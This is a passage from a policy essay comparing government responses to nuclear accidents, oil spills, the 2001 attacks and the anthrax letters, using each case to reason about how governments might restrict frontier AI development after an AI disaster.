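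| Italy | One-year pause in plans for new plants | June 2011 referendum struck down those plans | Cabinet approved a bill in 2025 to allow nuclear power again |
| Switzerland | Froze applications for new plants | Ban on new plants, which voters approved in 2017; old ones may run while safe | Government asked parliament in 2025 to lift the ban |
| Belgium | Stress tests; parties reaffirmed the phaseout law of 2003 | No new ban; later laws postponed some closures | Parliament repealed the phaseout in May 2025 |
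| Taiwan | Safety review; plan to let licenses expire | 2017 law to end nuclear power by 2025; a referendum repealed the deadline in 2018 | Last reactor closed in May 2025; state utility is preparing a restart |
| China | Suspended approvals of new reactors within a week | Stricter standards; approvals resumed in October 2012 | About 30 reactors under construction |
| France | Safety audit | 2015 law to cut nuclear power to half of electricity by 2025 | Parliament dropped the target in 2023; six large reactors planned |
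| Britain | Review by the chief nuclear inspector | No restriction on building | Two large plants under construction |
| United States | Regulator's task force | 2012 orders for backup equipment, vents and instruments | Two new reactors opened in 2023 and 2024; government wants many more |

China suspended new nuclear projects for nineteen months, the broadest such halt in any large nuclear program. France never came close to its target of cutting nuclear power to half of its electricity generation. It postponed the deadline to 2035, and parliament later dropped the target.

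Taiwan's law was a poor guide to what happened to its reactors. Voters removed the 2025 deadline for closing them less than two years after parliament adopted it, but the governing party still opposed nuclear power and let each license run out, so the last reactor closed on the original schedule. The American response was the most typical of a country with a large nuclear industry. The regulator required safer reactors and, eleven months after the accident, licensed two new ones at the Vogtle plant in Georgia.

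### How long opinion shifted

Support for nuclear power fell in most countries where pollsters compared attitudes shortly before and after the accident. *Natural Disaster, Environmental Concerns, Well-Being and Policy Action* (Goebel, Krekel and colleagues, 2014) used annual surveys of the same households. It found that concern about the environment rose by about 20% among Germans after the accident, but found no significant change in life satisfaction in Germany, Switzerland or Britain.

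Concern in Germany seems to have increased mainly because people feared a similar meltdown at home, which fits Slovic's idea of an accident as a signal. Concern declined again after the government closed the oldest reactors and committed itself to closing the rest, and the researchers attribute part of the decline to those decisions. After an AI disaster, a quick restriction on one product could likewise calm the public and reduce the pressure for a broader law. Germany passed its law within four months, before the pressure could ease.

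Public opinion then shifted more than the law did. In the week Germany closed its last reactors in April 2023, more than two thirds of Germans in a Forsa poll wanted to keep them running or even bring back old ones. In Japan, more people opposed restarts than supported them until 2022 or 2023, depending on the poll. Fading memory of the accident can't explain these shifts alone, since energy prices also rose sharply in 2022. But the German closures went ahead without majority support, which is evidence that a restriction can outlast the public opinion that produced it.

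### The longer record of nuclear accidents

Fifteen years is short for an industry whose plants run for forty years or more, so the older accidents at Three Mile Island and Chernobyl are a useful check. The American nuclear industry had lost its political protection before Three Mile Island, and Koomey and Hultman (2011), in *Was the Three Mile Island accident in 1979 the main cause...?*, found that it was also in serious economic trouble. About 40% of all American reactor cancellations came before 1979, and no reactor ordered after 1973 was ever finished.

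The companies' main problem was that they had too many power plants. Electricity demand grew by about 7% a year until the early 1970s, then by around 3%. Companies normally aimed for 15% to 20% more capacity than peak demand. By 1975 they had 35% more, and the surplus stayed above 30% until at least 1984. Interest rates reached about 20% around 1980, which was ruinous for projects that had to borrow for years before earning anything. Costs were also rising in France, Germany and Britain, which had no comparable accident.

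Koomey and Hultman accept that new safety rules after the accident delayed some reactors already under construction and made them more expensive, but they doubt that many new reactors would have been ordered without the accident. Their figures can't show how many of the later cancellations, which made up 60% of the total, would have happened anyway.

Poberejsky and Gex (2024) take the opposite view, arguing that the accident halted the growth of the American reactor fleet and held back innovation in nuclear physics. They estimate that replacing fossil fuels with nuclear power could have avoided 2.3 million premature deaths. They also describe the United States as on its way to 1,000 nuclear plants by 2000. Given the cancellations before 1979, the country was very unlikely to reach that number even without the accident.

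Csereklyei tested how nuclear accidents affected reactor construction in 31 countries, using the reactor capacity each country began building each year from 1965 to 2009. She controlled for energy consumption and for the capacity the country had started building the year before. Three Mile Island had a strong effect in the United States that lasted to the end of her data, but no detectable effect worldwide. Chernobyl reduced construction worldwide. Its effect wore off in China by 1995, in India by 1999 and in South Korea by 2005, but was still present in Germany, Belgium and Canada in 2009. She found no negative effect in Japan. The distance between a country's capital and Chernobyl did not predict how long the effect lasted.

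The direction of Csereklyei's result is believable, but the exact durations are not. For each country, she let the effects of three accidents last for any number of years, ran all 30,504 combinations and kept the one that fitted best. This method can mistake any long slump in construction for the effect of an accident. France, for example, probably stopped building because it already had nearly all the reactors it could use. The method also attributed reduced construction in China up to 2004 to a little-known 1969 accident at Lucens in Switzerland, which she considers implausible. When she allowed for a general downward trend, the estimated effect of Chernobyl shrank by about a third.

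Sweden shows why counting official decisions can be misleading. After Three Mile Island, it held a referendum that led to a decision to phase out nuclear power by 2010. Csereklyei cites the political scientist Daniel Nohrstedt, who concluded that there would have been no referendum without the accident, but that the parties' short-term interests were a major reason for holding it. Meanwhile, the government let power companies load fuel into new reactors. After Chernobyl, it did not speed up the phaseout, despite immense public pressure. In 2010, ten of Sweden's twelve reactors were still running, and parliament voted to allow replacements.

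### Why the same accident led to different laws

Party competition explains a good deal about which governments acted. Germany's Greens and Taiwan's Democratic Progressive Party had opposed nuclear power for decades and could win votes from parties that defended it. South Korea adopted a phaseout only in 2017, after a change of president, and dropped it after another change in 2022. In Britain and the United States, no party with a chance of leading the government made closing reactors a central promise. China's leaders faced no election and resumed approving reactors after a safety review.

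The parties are hard to separate from the movements behind them, since the German Greens grew out of the anti-nuclear protests. A prior movement also leaves laws and habits that a later government can return to. Italy voted against nuclear power in 1987, after Chernobyl, and again three months after Fukushima. But Belgium, which also had a phaseout law, moved in the opposite direction from Germany.

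The most likely reason countries responded differently is that some had much more nuclear power to replace than others. Reactors supplied about half of Belgium's electricity but only about a fifth of Germany's, and Germany had plenty of coal. France got about three quarters of its electricity from reactors and could hardly consider closing them. Italy had no working reactors to lose. But countries that could replace their reactors didn't always close them. China got only about 2% of its electricity from nuclear power in 2011 and could easily have stopped, but it wanted more electricity from every source.

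Energy dependence explains countries' responses less well. In research that Csereklyei reviews, Matthew Fuhrmann found that countries producing less of their own energy were more likely to build reactors, and both Japan and South Korea kept building after Chernobyl. Yet Taiwan, which imports nearly all its energy, closed every reactor, and Japan, which is almost as dependent, has left most of its reactors idle. Dependence may do more to bring nuclear power back after a restriction than to prevent one.

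Ten countries are too few to separate these explanations properly. Most plausibly, whether a country restricted nuclear power depended largely on whether an organized opposition had a policy ready, and whether the restriction lasted depended largely on the cost of doing without nuclear power. AI has organized critics, but no large party has built its identity on opposing it, as the Greens did with nuclear power, though that could change before a disaster happens.

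Switzerland banned new nuclear plants but let the existing ones run, which cost consumers little in the short term. A government that halted the training of more capable AI models but left existing ones in use would be making a similar choice. Businesses could keep the tools they already relied on and would not need to find substitutes, whereas a ban on using AI would disrupt them immediately.

Csereklyei found that countries which had recently started building reactors tended to start more, and Fuhrmann expected countries with an established nuclear industry to keep building after Fukushima and fewer new countries to join them. The United States and China both kept building reactors, and most frontier AI developers are based there. Many of the countries that could most easily ban the training of new frontier models have no company that trains them.

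## Exxon Valdez and Deepwater Horizon compared

Two American oil spills show how one country reacted to two accidents in the same industry. On March 24, 1989, the tanker *Exxon Valdez* hit a reef in Alaska's Prince William Sound and spilled almost 11 million gallons of oil. On April 20, 2010, the Deepwater Horizon, a rig drilling a well for BP in the Gulf of Mexico, exploded and killed 11 workers. The well leaked for 87 days and released more than ten times as much oil as the *Exxon Valdez*. Both spills drew enormous attention, but Congress passed a major safety law only after the *Exxon Valdez* spill.

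### A bill older than the spill

A House committee first held hearings on a general law on oil spill liability in 1975. It approved a bill in that Congress and in every later one, but none became law. A major obstacle was disagreement over whether a federal law should override state laws, some of which set no limit on what a polluter had to pay. According to the Texas Observer (1990), George Mitchell of Maine struggled for 14 years to tighten the law. Most of those years came before he became Senate majority leader in 1989.

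Legislators therefore had a bill to work from when the *Exxon Valdez* ran aground. Eight days before the spill, Representative Walter Jones had introduced the bill that became the Oil Pollution Act, according to a timeline by NOAA, the federal ocean agency. Mitchell introduced a Senate bill eleven days after the spill.

Even so, the law took almost 17 months. The Senate passed its version in August 1989 and the House in November, but negotiators then made little progress on reconciling the two. In June 1990, Crow (1990) suggested in *Watching Washington Fresh Spills May Prod Lawmakers* that new tanker accidents off New York and Galveston might push Congress to act. The negotiators reached agreement on July 26, both houses passed the bill unanimously, and President George H. W. Bush signed it on August 18. Moorman and Stone, in *Introducing the Oil Pollution Act of 1990*, attribute the unanimous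 vote to public concern about the *Exxon Valdez* and about three other spills that happened within 24 hours of one another.

Even after a famous disaster, a drafted bill may therefore not pass if its details are still in dispute. If a bill stalled after an AI disaster, a second, much smaller incident a year later could determine whether it passes.

### What the Oil Pollution Act required

Congress described the purpose of the *Oil Pollution Act of 1990* as limiting liability for oil pollution and setting up a fund to compensate victims. The act also required new tankers in American waters to have double hulls, so that a hole in the outer hull would not necessarily release oil, and phased out single-hulled tankers by 2015. Owners had to prepare plans for a worst-case spill, and states could keep their own stricter liability laws.

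The liability limit for a tanker of more than 3,000 gross tons was $10 million or $1,200 per gross ton, whichever was greater, according to Environment Hawai'i's *Congress Gets Tough On Spillers*. A tanker of 100,000 gross tons would have a limit of $120 million, while the first two years of the *Exxon Valdez* cleanup cost more than $2 billion. The limit did not apply to owners who were grossly negligent or broke federal safety rules, so a careless company could owe much more.

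The act did almost nothing to restrict drilling. The Environmental and Energy Study Institute's *1990 Oil Spill Bill* (1990) lists one such measure, a ban on drilling off North Carolina until October 1991. The spill also limited drilling less directly, as a Senate bill to open Alaska's Arctic National Wildlife Refuge to drilling stalled after it. A disaster can thus delay an industry's expansion without producing any new restriction, and a count of new laws would not include that delay.

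The double-hull requirement has lasted 36 years, probably partly because the International Maritime Organization adopted a similar standard in 1992 and because owners who had already bought double-hulled ships had little to gain from repeal. AI developers would have to pay for a required safety test with every new model, so they would keep having a reason to oppose it. A rule that changed the design of AI chips or data centers might last longer than a testing requirement.

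### The 2010 drilling moratorium

The response to Deepwater Horizon began much faster, because the Interior Department, which leases the seabed to oil companies, could act without Congress. On May 28, 2010, Interior Secretary Ken Salazar ordered a six-month halt to drilling in water more than 500 feet deep. The AI equivalent would be closer to a halt in training new models than a ban on using current ones, since companies could not develop new sources of oil but could keep selling oil from wells already in production.

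Hornbeck Offshore Services, a Louisiana company that supplies drilling rigs, sued along with other firms. The dispute then went through several stages:

- On June 22, a federal judge in New Orleans blocked the moratorium. As Russell (2010), in *Moratorium Struck Down*, explains, the judge thought the companies would probably succeed in showing that the department had acted arbitrarily.
- On July 8, an appeals court refused to reinstate the moratorium while the government appealed.
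- On July 12, Salazar issued a second moratorium, to last until the end of November. It defined the forbidden drilling by the type of rig and equipment instead of the depth of the water, as OMB Watch, a group that monitored federal regulation, reported.
- On October 12, he lifted it, about seven weeks early.

The judge's main objection was that the department had not explained why the failure of one rig showed an immediate danger on all the others. AI companies could make the same argument against a general halt to training. If one developer's model caused a disaster, its competitors would say their own models had different training and safeguards. The government would need evidence of a weakness common to all the models, which might be hard to gather in the first few weeks.

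The lawsuit made little difference to drilling, however. OMB Watch noted that companies seemed unlikely to resume despite the injunction, probably because few would start an expensive well that the government might soon stop again. In February 2011, the same judge held the department in contempt for imposing the second moratorium, according to the Environmental Law Reporter's *Hornbeck Offshore Services, LLC v. Salazar* (2011). A divided appeals court overturned that ruling in 2012. The majority saw the second moratorium as a successful "end-run" around the injunction, according to the law firm Baker Donelson's *Department of Interior Choreographs a Creative and Strategic Ballet Through the Moratorium*.

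The two moratoriums together covered about four and a half months, but companies had to wait longer to drill. They needed permits that met new safety requirements, and the department did not approve the first deepwater well of the kind it had halted until the end of February 2011. The need for permission prolonged the stoppage by months after the formal halt ended, compared with years for Japan's idle reactors.

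### What happened to oil production

The table gives annual oil production in the federal waters of the Gulf. The figures come from the *Annual Summary of Production for Entire Region* (2026) by the Bureau of Safety and Environmental Enforcement (BSEE), the offshore safety regulator set up after the Deepwater Horizon spill.

| Year | Millions of barrels | Notes |
|---|---|---|
| 2007 | 468 | |
| 2008 | 423 | Hurricanes Gustav and Ike |
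| 2009 | 570 | Last full year before the spill |
| 2010 | 567 | Spill and moratorium |
| 2011 | 482 | |
| 2013 | 459 | Lowest year after the spill |
| 2016 | 586 | First year above the 2009 level |
| 2025 | 708 | 24% above 2009 |

Production hardly changed in the year of the moratorium and reached its low point three years later, 20% below 2009. The delay makes sense because a deepwater well can take years to go from drilling to production. The effects of a halt in AI training would probably be delayed too. Customers might not notice until the next generation of models failed to appear, so early public complaints would be a poor measure of the losses the halt caused.

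The moratorium can't account for the whole decline, because older wells produce less each year and 2009 was an unusually good year. The low of 2013 was only about 2% below the average for 2005 to 2007. The moratorium also did not permanently shrink the industry. Production in the first half of 2026 was 10% higher than a year earlier, according to *United States on track for record crude oil production in 2026* (2026), a report from the EIA, the federal energy statistics agency. The blog Bud's Offshore Energy (2026) cites monthly EIA figures that show a record of 2.12 million barrels a day in April and just under 2 million in June.

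### A new regulator, and its partial undoing

Before the spill, one agency, the Minerals Management Service, leased the seabed, collected the government's share of the revenue and enforced safety rules. This gave it a reason to favor drilling over caution. Salazar ordered its breakup in May 2010, and by late 2011 the Bureau of Ocean Energy Management handled leasing, BSEE enforced safety rules, and a separate office collected revenue.

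This arrangement lasted almost 15 years. On July 10, 2026, Interior Secretary Doug Burgum signed *Establishment of the Marine Minerals Administration*, an order that combined leasing and safety in a single bureau again. The revenue office remains separate. The order gives the bureau's director nine months to settle its structure and keeps all existing safety regulations in force. Part of the stated justification for the merger is that reviews of the disaster mainly blamed the companies' operations, not the way the old agency was organized.

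That argument is incomplete. Companies did cause the blowout, but reviews by the department and a presidential commission also called for separating safety oversight from other functions (E&E News, *Shrunken offshore energy regulator faces an outsize challenge*). Former investigators warned that recombining the agencies could weaken oversight (Stevenson 2026, *Interior seals offshore energy agency merger*).

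Staffing may matter more than the merger. The administration proposed cutting the two bureaus' combined staff by 20%, according to *Dems request probe of offshore agency reorganization*, an article republished by the Office of Rep. Huffman. A House spending bill would cut the safety bureau's budget by 11%. The safety bureau survived for a long time, as Downs would have expected, but it may now disappear before the rules it enforces do.

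The most important of those rules took six years to write. The well-control rule of April 2016 set standards for well design and for blowout preventers, the stacks of valves that are supposed to seal a well in an emergency and that failed to do so on Deepwater Horizon. Each later administration revised it:

| Year | President | Change |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | Trump | Revised 68 of the rule's 342 provisions and left the rest unchanged |
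| 2023 | Biden | Reversed some of the 2019 changes |
| 2026 | Trump | Proposed giving companies 120 days instead of 90 to begin investigating a failed blowout preventer, and reducing paperwork |

The Interior Department said in *BSEE Finalizes Improved Blowout Preventer and Well Control Regulations* that none of its 2019 changes to the well control rule contradicted the 424 recommendations that followed Deepwater Horizon. In 2023, under a different president, the department said the 2019 revision had weakened certain safety provisions.

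These disputes concern a fairly small part of the rule. BSEE estimates in its Federal Register notice (2026) that the 2026 proposal would save the whole industry about $434,000 over ten years, a trivial sum for companies that drill in deep water. Exceptions may have weakened the rule more than the revisions did. The Harvard Environmental and Energy Law Program's *BSEE Blowout Preventer and Well Control Rule* (2026) cites reporting that the bureau had granted 1,700 waivers by May 2019, though it is unclear from that number alone how many of them affected safety.

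In August 2026 the department also proposed easing safety requirements for offshore drilling in the Arctic, the Trump administration's second attempt to do so, according to *Interior moves to ease Obama-era Arctic drilling requirements* (Anchondo, 2026).

### Why Congress acted in 1990 and not in 2010

The 1990 act required offshore operators to pay the full cost of cleanup but capped their liability for damages at $75 million. After Deepwater Horizon, the House passed a broad bill that would have removed the cap and tightened drilling rules. The vote, on July 30, 2010, was 209 to 193, but the Senate never voted on the bill. Two years later Congress passed a law that sent most of the water-pollution fines from the spill to the Gulf states. This difference between the two bills fits Healy and Malhotra's finding that voters reward relief more than prevention.

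Party control alone doesn't explain the difference. A Democratic Congress and a Republican president agreed on a law in 1990, but the 2010 bill failed even though Democrats held the presidency and both houses of Congress. Mulkern, a reporter who compared the two periods in 2010, found that Democrats, Republicans, industry and environmental groups had all accepted the need for legislation after the *Exxon Valdez*. By 2010, offshore drilling was part of a wider fight over energy and climate policy, and the Democrats lacked the 60 Senate votes needed to end a filibuster. Party control mattered more for the regulations, which changed direction with each new president.

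The amount of prior work on the proposals also mattered. In 1989, Congress had a bill that committees had worked on for years, whereas the 2010 proposals to overhaul offshore drilling had much less groundwork behind them. In June 2010, BP also agreed to set aside $20 billion for claims, far above the liability cap, which made changing the cap less urgent. A rich AI company might likewise reduce the pressure for a new law by compensating its victims quickly.

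Local dependence on oil probably made the moratorium harder to sustain. Louisiana had suffered some of the worst damage from the spill, but many of its residents worked on rigs or supplied them, and politicians there from both parties opposed the moratorium. Alaska depended on oil at least as much in 1989, but the Oil Pollution Act made shipping oil safer and more expensive without requiring Alaskans to produce less of it.

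Two spills can't show how much each of these differences mattered. One was a shipping accident and the other a drilling accident, and American politics became much more polarized in the 21 years between them. But Deepwater Horizon does show that a huge, long and heavily televised disaster can fail to produce a major safety law even when one party controls the government. A journal article, *The Oil Pollution Act of 1990*, presents that law as part of a pattern in which environmental crises lead Congress to act, with the toxic waste at Love Canal and the chemical disaster at Bhopal as other examples. The later Deepwater Horizon spill does not fit this pattern well.

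The moratorium also depended on the federal government's unusual legal power over offshore drilling. The government controls the seabed, and companies drill there under leases that let the Interior Department suspend their work. AI developers train models in private data centers and do not need a federal lease, so a president who wanted to stop them within weeks would need another source of authority.

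## Security crackdowns after September 11 and the anthrax letters

Governments can obtain emergency powers quickly when people see a danger as a threat to national security. Political scientists call it securitization when officials treat a matter as a security threat that justifies emergency measures. It happened twice in the United States in the autumn of 2001. On September 11, terrorists hijacked four airliners and killed nearly 3,000 people. A week later, someone began mailing letters containing anthrax spores, which killed five people and made 17 others ill.

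September 11 and the anthrax letters were deliberate attacks, unlike the reactor accidents and oil spills. Their closest AI equivalent is misuse, such as a criminal using a model to design a pathogen or shut down hospital computers. The attacks are weaker guides to how governments would react to a loss of control over an AI system.

### Grounding the airlines, then rescuing them

By 9:03 on the morning of September 11, two planes had hit the World Trade Center. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) responded with the first national ground stop in American history, according to the National Archives' *Shutting Down the Sky* (2021). By 9:45 it had closed the national airspace, according to *Restrictions and Regulations* by the FAA historian Hannah Chan. The FAA could act within minutes because it already controlled the airspace. Airlines began flying again on September 13, and FlightGlobal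 reported that the order was lifted as airports met new security requirements. The complete halt to commercial flying was by far the strictest measure of the period, and it lasted two days.

Congress's first aviation law after the attacks was a rescue. President George W. Bush signed it on September 22, eleven days after the hijackings. American Action Forum's *Evaluating Assistance to the Airlines* (2020) describes its main provisions:

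- up to $5 billion in grants to airlines, and up to $10 billion in loans and loan guarantees
- help with the cost of insurance against war and terrorism
- a delay in tax payments worth an estimated $1.4 billion
- a federal fund for victims, as an alternative to mass lawsuits

The grants covered losses from the government's grounding order and from the fall in travel through the end of the year. The government eventually paid $4.6 billion in grants, according to *Aviation Assistance* (2003), a report by the GAO, Congress's auditor. Airlines used only $1.6 billion of the credit, and taxpayers made money on it. United and US Airways went bankrupt despite the aid.

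The airlines faced a more immediate threat from their insurers, which generally canceled coverage for war and terrorism, then offered to restore it with lower limits and much higher prices. The 14 largest airlines' combined annual premium for this coverage rose from about $12 million to more than $700 million. The government began selling the coverage itself, and by 2003 it had provided $113 billion in coverage to 71 airlines. Even without a new law, insurers could similarly make it very expensive to sell AI services after a major attack. A government that considered the industry essential might then take on the risk.

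The main security law, the Aviation and Transportation Security Act, was enacted on November 19. It created the Transportation Security Administration (TSA) and gave the agency a year to replace private passenger screeners at all 429 commercial airports with federal employees. It also required all checked bags to be screened for explosives by the end of 2002. Only 5% had been screened before the attacks. The number of screeners rose from about 16,200 to 56,000.

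Nearly all these rules governed who and what could board an airplane. Airlines also had to strengthen their cockpit doors. The hijackers had used the planes' fuel as a weapon, but Congress did not limit the size, range or fuel capacity of new airliners. Manufacturers continued to design larger aircraft, which is the closest thing in aviation to developing frontier AI.

The restrictions hit private pilots near Washington much harder than the airlines. The government set up a no-fly zone around the capital, and three small Maryland airports inside it stayed closed to nearly all private flights until February 2002. When they reopened, pilots had to give fingerprints, pass a background check and file a plan for each flight. Activity at one of them, College Park Airport, fell by 92%. Strict rules still applied twenty years after the attacks, according to Chan. The airlines were too important to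 the economy to keep grounded, unlike private pilots. After an AI attack, small companies and university laboratories might likewise face stricter and longer-lasting limits than the largest developers.

### Lost trips, road deaths and the price of a life saved

The new security measures also discouraged people from flying. Airports introduced them on different dates in 2002, so *The Impact of Post-9/11 Airport Security Measures* (Blalock, Kadiyali and Simon, 2007) compares changes in passenger numbers at airports that had started screening bags with changes at airports that had not. As a check, it also looks at passengers changing planes at the same airports, who did not have to go through security there.

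Baggage screening reduced the number of passengers starting their trips at an airport by about 6%, and by about 9% at the 50 busiest airports. On trips of less than 500 miles from those busy airports, where driving was a realistic alternative, passenger numbers fell by about 16%. The number of connecting passengers did not fall, which suggests that the screening itself was responsible. Replacing private passenger screeners with federal ones had little effect.

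Blalock and colleagues then estimated that baggage screening cost the airlines $1.1 billion in revenue in the last quarter of 2002 and caused about 129 additional road deaths. To estimate the deaths, they multiplied 3.2 million lost trips by 2.7 boardings per trip and applied an estimate from their other research that 15 more people die on the roads for every million fewer boardings.

The figure of 129 is better read as an estimate of the extra deaths in a typical quarter under full screening than as a count of deaths in late 2002. The calculation applies the 6% fall to the whole country and the whole quarter, but 33 of the 50 busiest airports seem to have started screening bags only after November 19, most of them in the last days of December. The researchers call the estimate very rough, and could not tell how long the fall in travel lasted. *The Impact of the 9/11 Terrorist Attacks* (2006),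 a briefing by IATA, the airlines' trade association, cites several academic studies that found a permanent reduction in air travel, but these studies combined the effects of the attacks with those of the security measures that followed.

Some of the new measures were much better value than others. Engineer Mark Stewart and political scientist John Mueller estimated in a 2008 report, *Assessing the Risks, Costs and Benefits of United States Aviation Security Measures*, that stronger cockpit doors cost $800,000 per life saved, compared with $180 million for armed air marshals. US regulators typically accept a cost of $1 million to $10 million per life saved.

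Ten years later, Stewart and Mueller (2018) found in *Risk and economic assessment of U.S. aviation security for passenger-borne bomb attacks* that the marshals, who cost over $1 billion a year, still failed the test. They assumed that marshals were on one flight in five and would prevent a bombing one time in twenty when present, so the program would stop about one attempt in a hundred. These numbers are judgments, since there have been too few attacks to measure them. But even a sixfold increase in the marshals' success rate barely changed the overall risk.

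Bruce Schneier, the security expert who coined the term "security theater," likewise told Rahmanan for *An ode to America's most useless federal agency* (2026) that the most important improvements were the cockpit doors and passengers' new willingness to fight back. Protecting likely targets, for example by fixing software flaws or checking orders for synthetic DNA, might be a similarly cheap measure against AI misuse. The air marshal program's long survival suggests that politicians might not choose measures by their value or drop the poor ones later. An official who cancels a security program gets little credit for the savings and could take much of the blame for the next attack.

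### Which measures lasted

The table shows how long some of the restrictions and powers survived.

| Measure | Start | What happened to it |
|---|---|---|
| Grounding of airlines | September 11, 2001 | Began to lift after two days |
| Federal screening by the TSA | 2002 | Still in place; the administration wants private companies to take over |
| Removing shoes | Required from 2006 | Ended in July 2025 |
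| 3.4-ounce limit on liquids | 2006 | Still in force in September 2026 |
| 14 surveillance provisions of the Patriot Act | October 2001 | Permanent since 2006 |
| Two other surveillance provisions of the Patriot Act | October 2001 | Expired in March 2020 after several renewals |

Near misses can produce rules that last for decades. The rules on shoes and liquids both followed failed attacks. In December 2001 a passenger tried to light a bomb in his shoe, and in 2006 British police stopped a plot to blow up airliners with liquid explosives.

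Homeland Security Secretary Kristi Noem ended the shoe rule on July 8, 2025, citing better technology and the other layers of screening, according to Michigan Public's *Shoes off at the airport?* (2025). One of those layers was the Real ID law, which sets standards for identity documents. Congress passed it in 2005, but the government began to enforce it at airports only in May 2025, according to AARP.

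Officials relaxed the shoe rule first for people they had already checked. According to Axios' *TSA's shoe removal rule gets the boot* (2025), members of PreCheck, which costs about $78 for five years, have been able to keep their shoes on since 2013. The TSA is considering letting them carry full water bottles too, though the limit on other liquids remains, according to CBS News' *Some TSA PreCheck travelers may be able to bring full water bottles*. These exemptions probably helped the general rules survive, because frequent travelers, who had the most reason to complain, could pay to avoid them.

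The Patriot Act, which Bush signed on October 26, 2001, gave the government wider powers of surveillance and investigation. Congress set 16 of its provisions to expire at the end of 2005, but in 2006 it made 14 of them permanent. The other two covered wiretaps that follow a suspect from phone to phone and access to business records. Congress renewed them repeatedly, ended the bulk collection of phone records in 2015, and let both lapse after more than 18 years, when the House and Senate could not agree on another renewal.

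A restriction on AI companies would probably not last as long as these security measures did. The surveillance powers had a powerful defender in the FBI, which used them and wanted to keep them. The shoe rule inconvenienced hundreds of millions of passengers, but none of them enough to campaign against it. A limit on training would fall on a few rich companies with strong reasons to lobby for its repeal. Identity checks for AI users would be more like the shoe rule and could last much longer.

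The TSA has fared much as Downs would have predicted. It turned 25 in November 2026, amid a fight over its funding and privatization that Peterson (2026) describes in *After the 9/11 Attacks, the TSA Was Created*. In *TSA Privatization Returns Airport Security to a Dangerous Past*, Wimbish (2026) reports that the Trump administration wants private companies to do the screening again, as they did before the attacks. Even then, passengers would still have to go through screening.

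Congress also created the Department of Homeland Security in 2002, although the Bush administration was at first reluctant. Birkland argues that the reorganization made the country less prepared for natural disasters, because the Federal Emergency Management Agency became part of the new department and shifted its focus from floods and storms to terrorism. He notes that the agency's decline had begun before the attacks. A crackdown on AI misuse could do similar damage if it moved a government's AI safety specialists into a security agency and left fewer of them to study loss of control.

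### Tighter rules and more laboratories after the anthrax letters

The anthrax letters led to a crackdown on laboratories. Since 1997, American laboratories had needed to register with the government to transfer certain dangerous pathogens and toxins, known as select agents, but not to keep them. The Patriot Act made it a crime to possess biological agents without a legitimate purpose such as research. It also barred several groups from handling select agents, including people convicted of serious crimes and most citizens of countries the United States listed as sponsors of terrorism.

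A second law, in June 2002, required laboratories to register if they possessed select agents at all. Everyone with access to the agents needed clearance based on an FBI background check. These rules have stayed in force for two decades after public fear of anthrax faded, and in 2012 the government added stricter ones for the most dangerous agents.

At the same time, the government paid for far more research on the same pathogens. Biodefense funding at the National Institutes of Health grew from around $50 million in 2001 to more than $1.5 billion a year by 2004. A 2004 law set aside another $5.6 billion to buy vaccines and treatments over ten years. Federal auditors later found that the number of laboratories registered to handle select agents at the second-highest level of biological containment rose from 415 in 2004 to 1,362 in 2008. They also found that no single agency was responsible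 for deciding how many the country needed.

This expansion is odd if the FBI is right about who sent the anthrax letters, because the government trained and cleared thousands more people to do work similar to the suspect's. In 2008 the FBI concluded that the sender was Bruce Ivins, an authorized biodefense specialist who researched vaccines at the US Army's laboratory at Fort Detrick, Maryland. Ivins killed himself before prosecutors could charge him, so no court tested the evidence, and a scientific panel said in 2011 that the laboratory evidence alone could not prove where the spores came from.

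The spending was defensible, because the letters had shown how unprepared the country was for a biological attack, and new vaccines would protect people no matter who attacked next. But within months of the letters, long before most of the new laboratories opened, investigators suspected someone with access to an American laboratory. The background checks were also poorly suited to the problem. Ivins kept his access for years after they began, and formal rules for assessing the reliability of staff who handled the most dangerous agents came only in 2012.

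Five deaths would probably not have caused such a strong reaction at another time. The letters arrived in the weeks after September 11, when Congress was already writing security laws and many people assumed that the same terrorists were responsible. The anthrax case is therefore poor evidence of how a government would react to a small AI attack in a calm year, though it is better evidence of how one would react if an earlier incident had already frightened the public.

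### What a similar crackdown on AI would cover

Most of the measures from 2001 and 2002 have a plausible AI equivalent. Only some of them would affect frontier development.

| Measure after the 2001 attacks | AI equivalent | Likely effect on frontier development |
|---|---|---|
| Identity checks and screening of passengers | Identity checks for users of powerful models | Almost none |
| PreCheck | Tiered access, with fewer limits for vetted users | Almost none |
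| Ban on select agents for certain foreign citizens | Export controls on models or chips | Little at home; possibly large abroad |
| Registration and background checks for laboratories | Licenses and staff vetting for companies that hold dangerous models | Higher costs and some delay |
| Biodefense money | Public money for defensive AI | Faster development |

Tiered access would probably appeal to both developers and governments. A company could let verified security researchers use a model to search for software flaws while blocking the same requests from everyone else. The company would keep its customers, and officials could say they had acted. Export controls would be attractive because the foreigners they restrict don't vote. The government has already used them in its June 2026 order on Anthropic's Claude models.

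The rules for laboratories are the most important parallel because they apply even to possessing dangerous pathogens. A similar AI law could require a company to register a model once internal tests showed that the model could help someone make a biological weapon, even if the company never planned to release it. Staff would need background checks, and the company would have to protect the weights from theft. Such a law would regulate frontier development without stopping it.

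Defensive spending could outweigh the effect of the restrictions. Vaccine research for biodefense requires dangerous pathogens, and AI research for cyberdefense requires models that are good at finding ways into computer systems. After an attack with AI, security agencies would probably want better models than the attackers had, and they might pay the leading developers to build them. A politician could support both tighter rules for users and more money for developers, much as Congress did with pathogens.

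### Models that anyone can copy

Airport security works, to the extent it does, because passengers have to go through a checkpoint. A developer that keeps a model on its own servers has a similar checkpoint, where it can identify users, refuse requests and close accounts. An open-weight model has no such checkpoint, and users can train it further to remove its refusals.

AI models are easier to copy and move than dangerous pathogens. Growing pathogens safely takes equipment and skill, and moving them means carrying a physical sample, while someone can send a copy of a model's weights across the world in hours. A law against possessing a particular model would be very hard to enforce once thousands of people had copies.

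Investigators might also struggle to find out which model an attacker had used. The FBI could compare the anthrax in the letters with samples from laboratories, but still took almost seven years to name a culprit. An attacker who ran an open-weight model at home would leave no record with its developer. Politicians would almost certainly act before investigators finished, and might restrict the best-known AI companies in response to an attack that involved none of their models.

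If investigators traced the attack to an open-weight model, the most direct response would be to ban developers from publishing the weights of comparable models. Companies that sell access through their own servers might welcome the ban because it would remove cheaper competitors. But it would not recall the model used in the attack or bind developers in other countries. If attacks continued, officials would have a stronger argument for controlling the supply of chips and the training of new models, since they could no longer control who used the old ones.

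## Why fatal accidents rarely end strategic technology programs

After the anthrax letters, the US government restricted research on dangerous pathogens but also paid for much more of it. Governments have protected some other technologies even more firmly because they considered those technologies vital to national security or prestige. If the United States or China comes to see frontier AI the same way, it might respond to an AI disaster more as governments respond to the loss of a submarine, by continuing the program, than as they respond to an oil spill, by restricting the industry.

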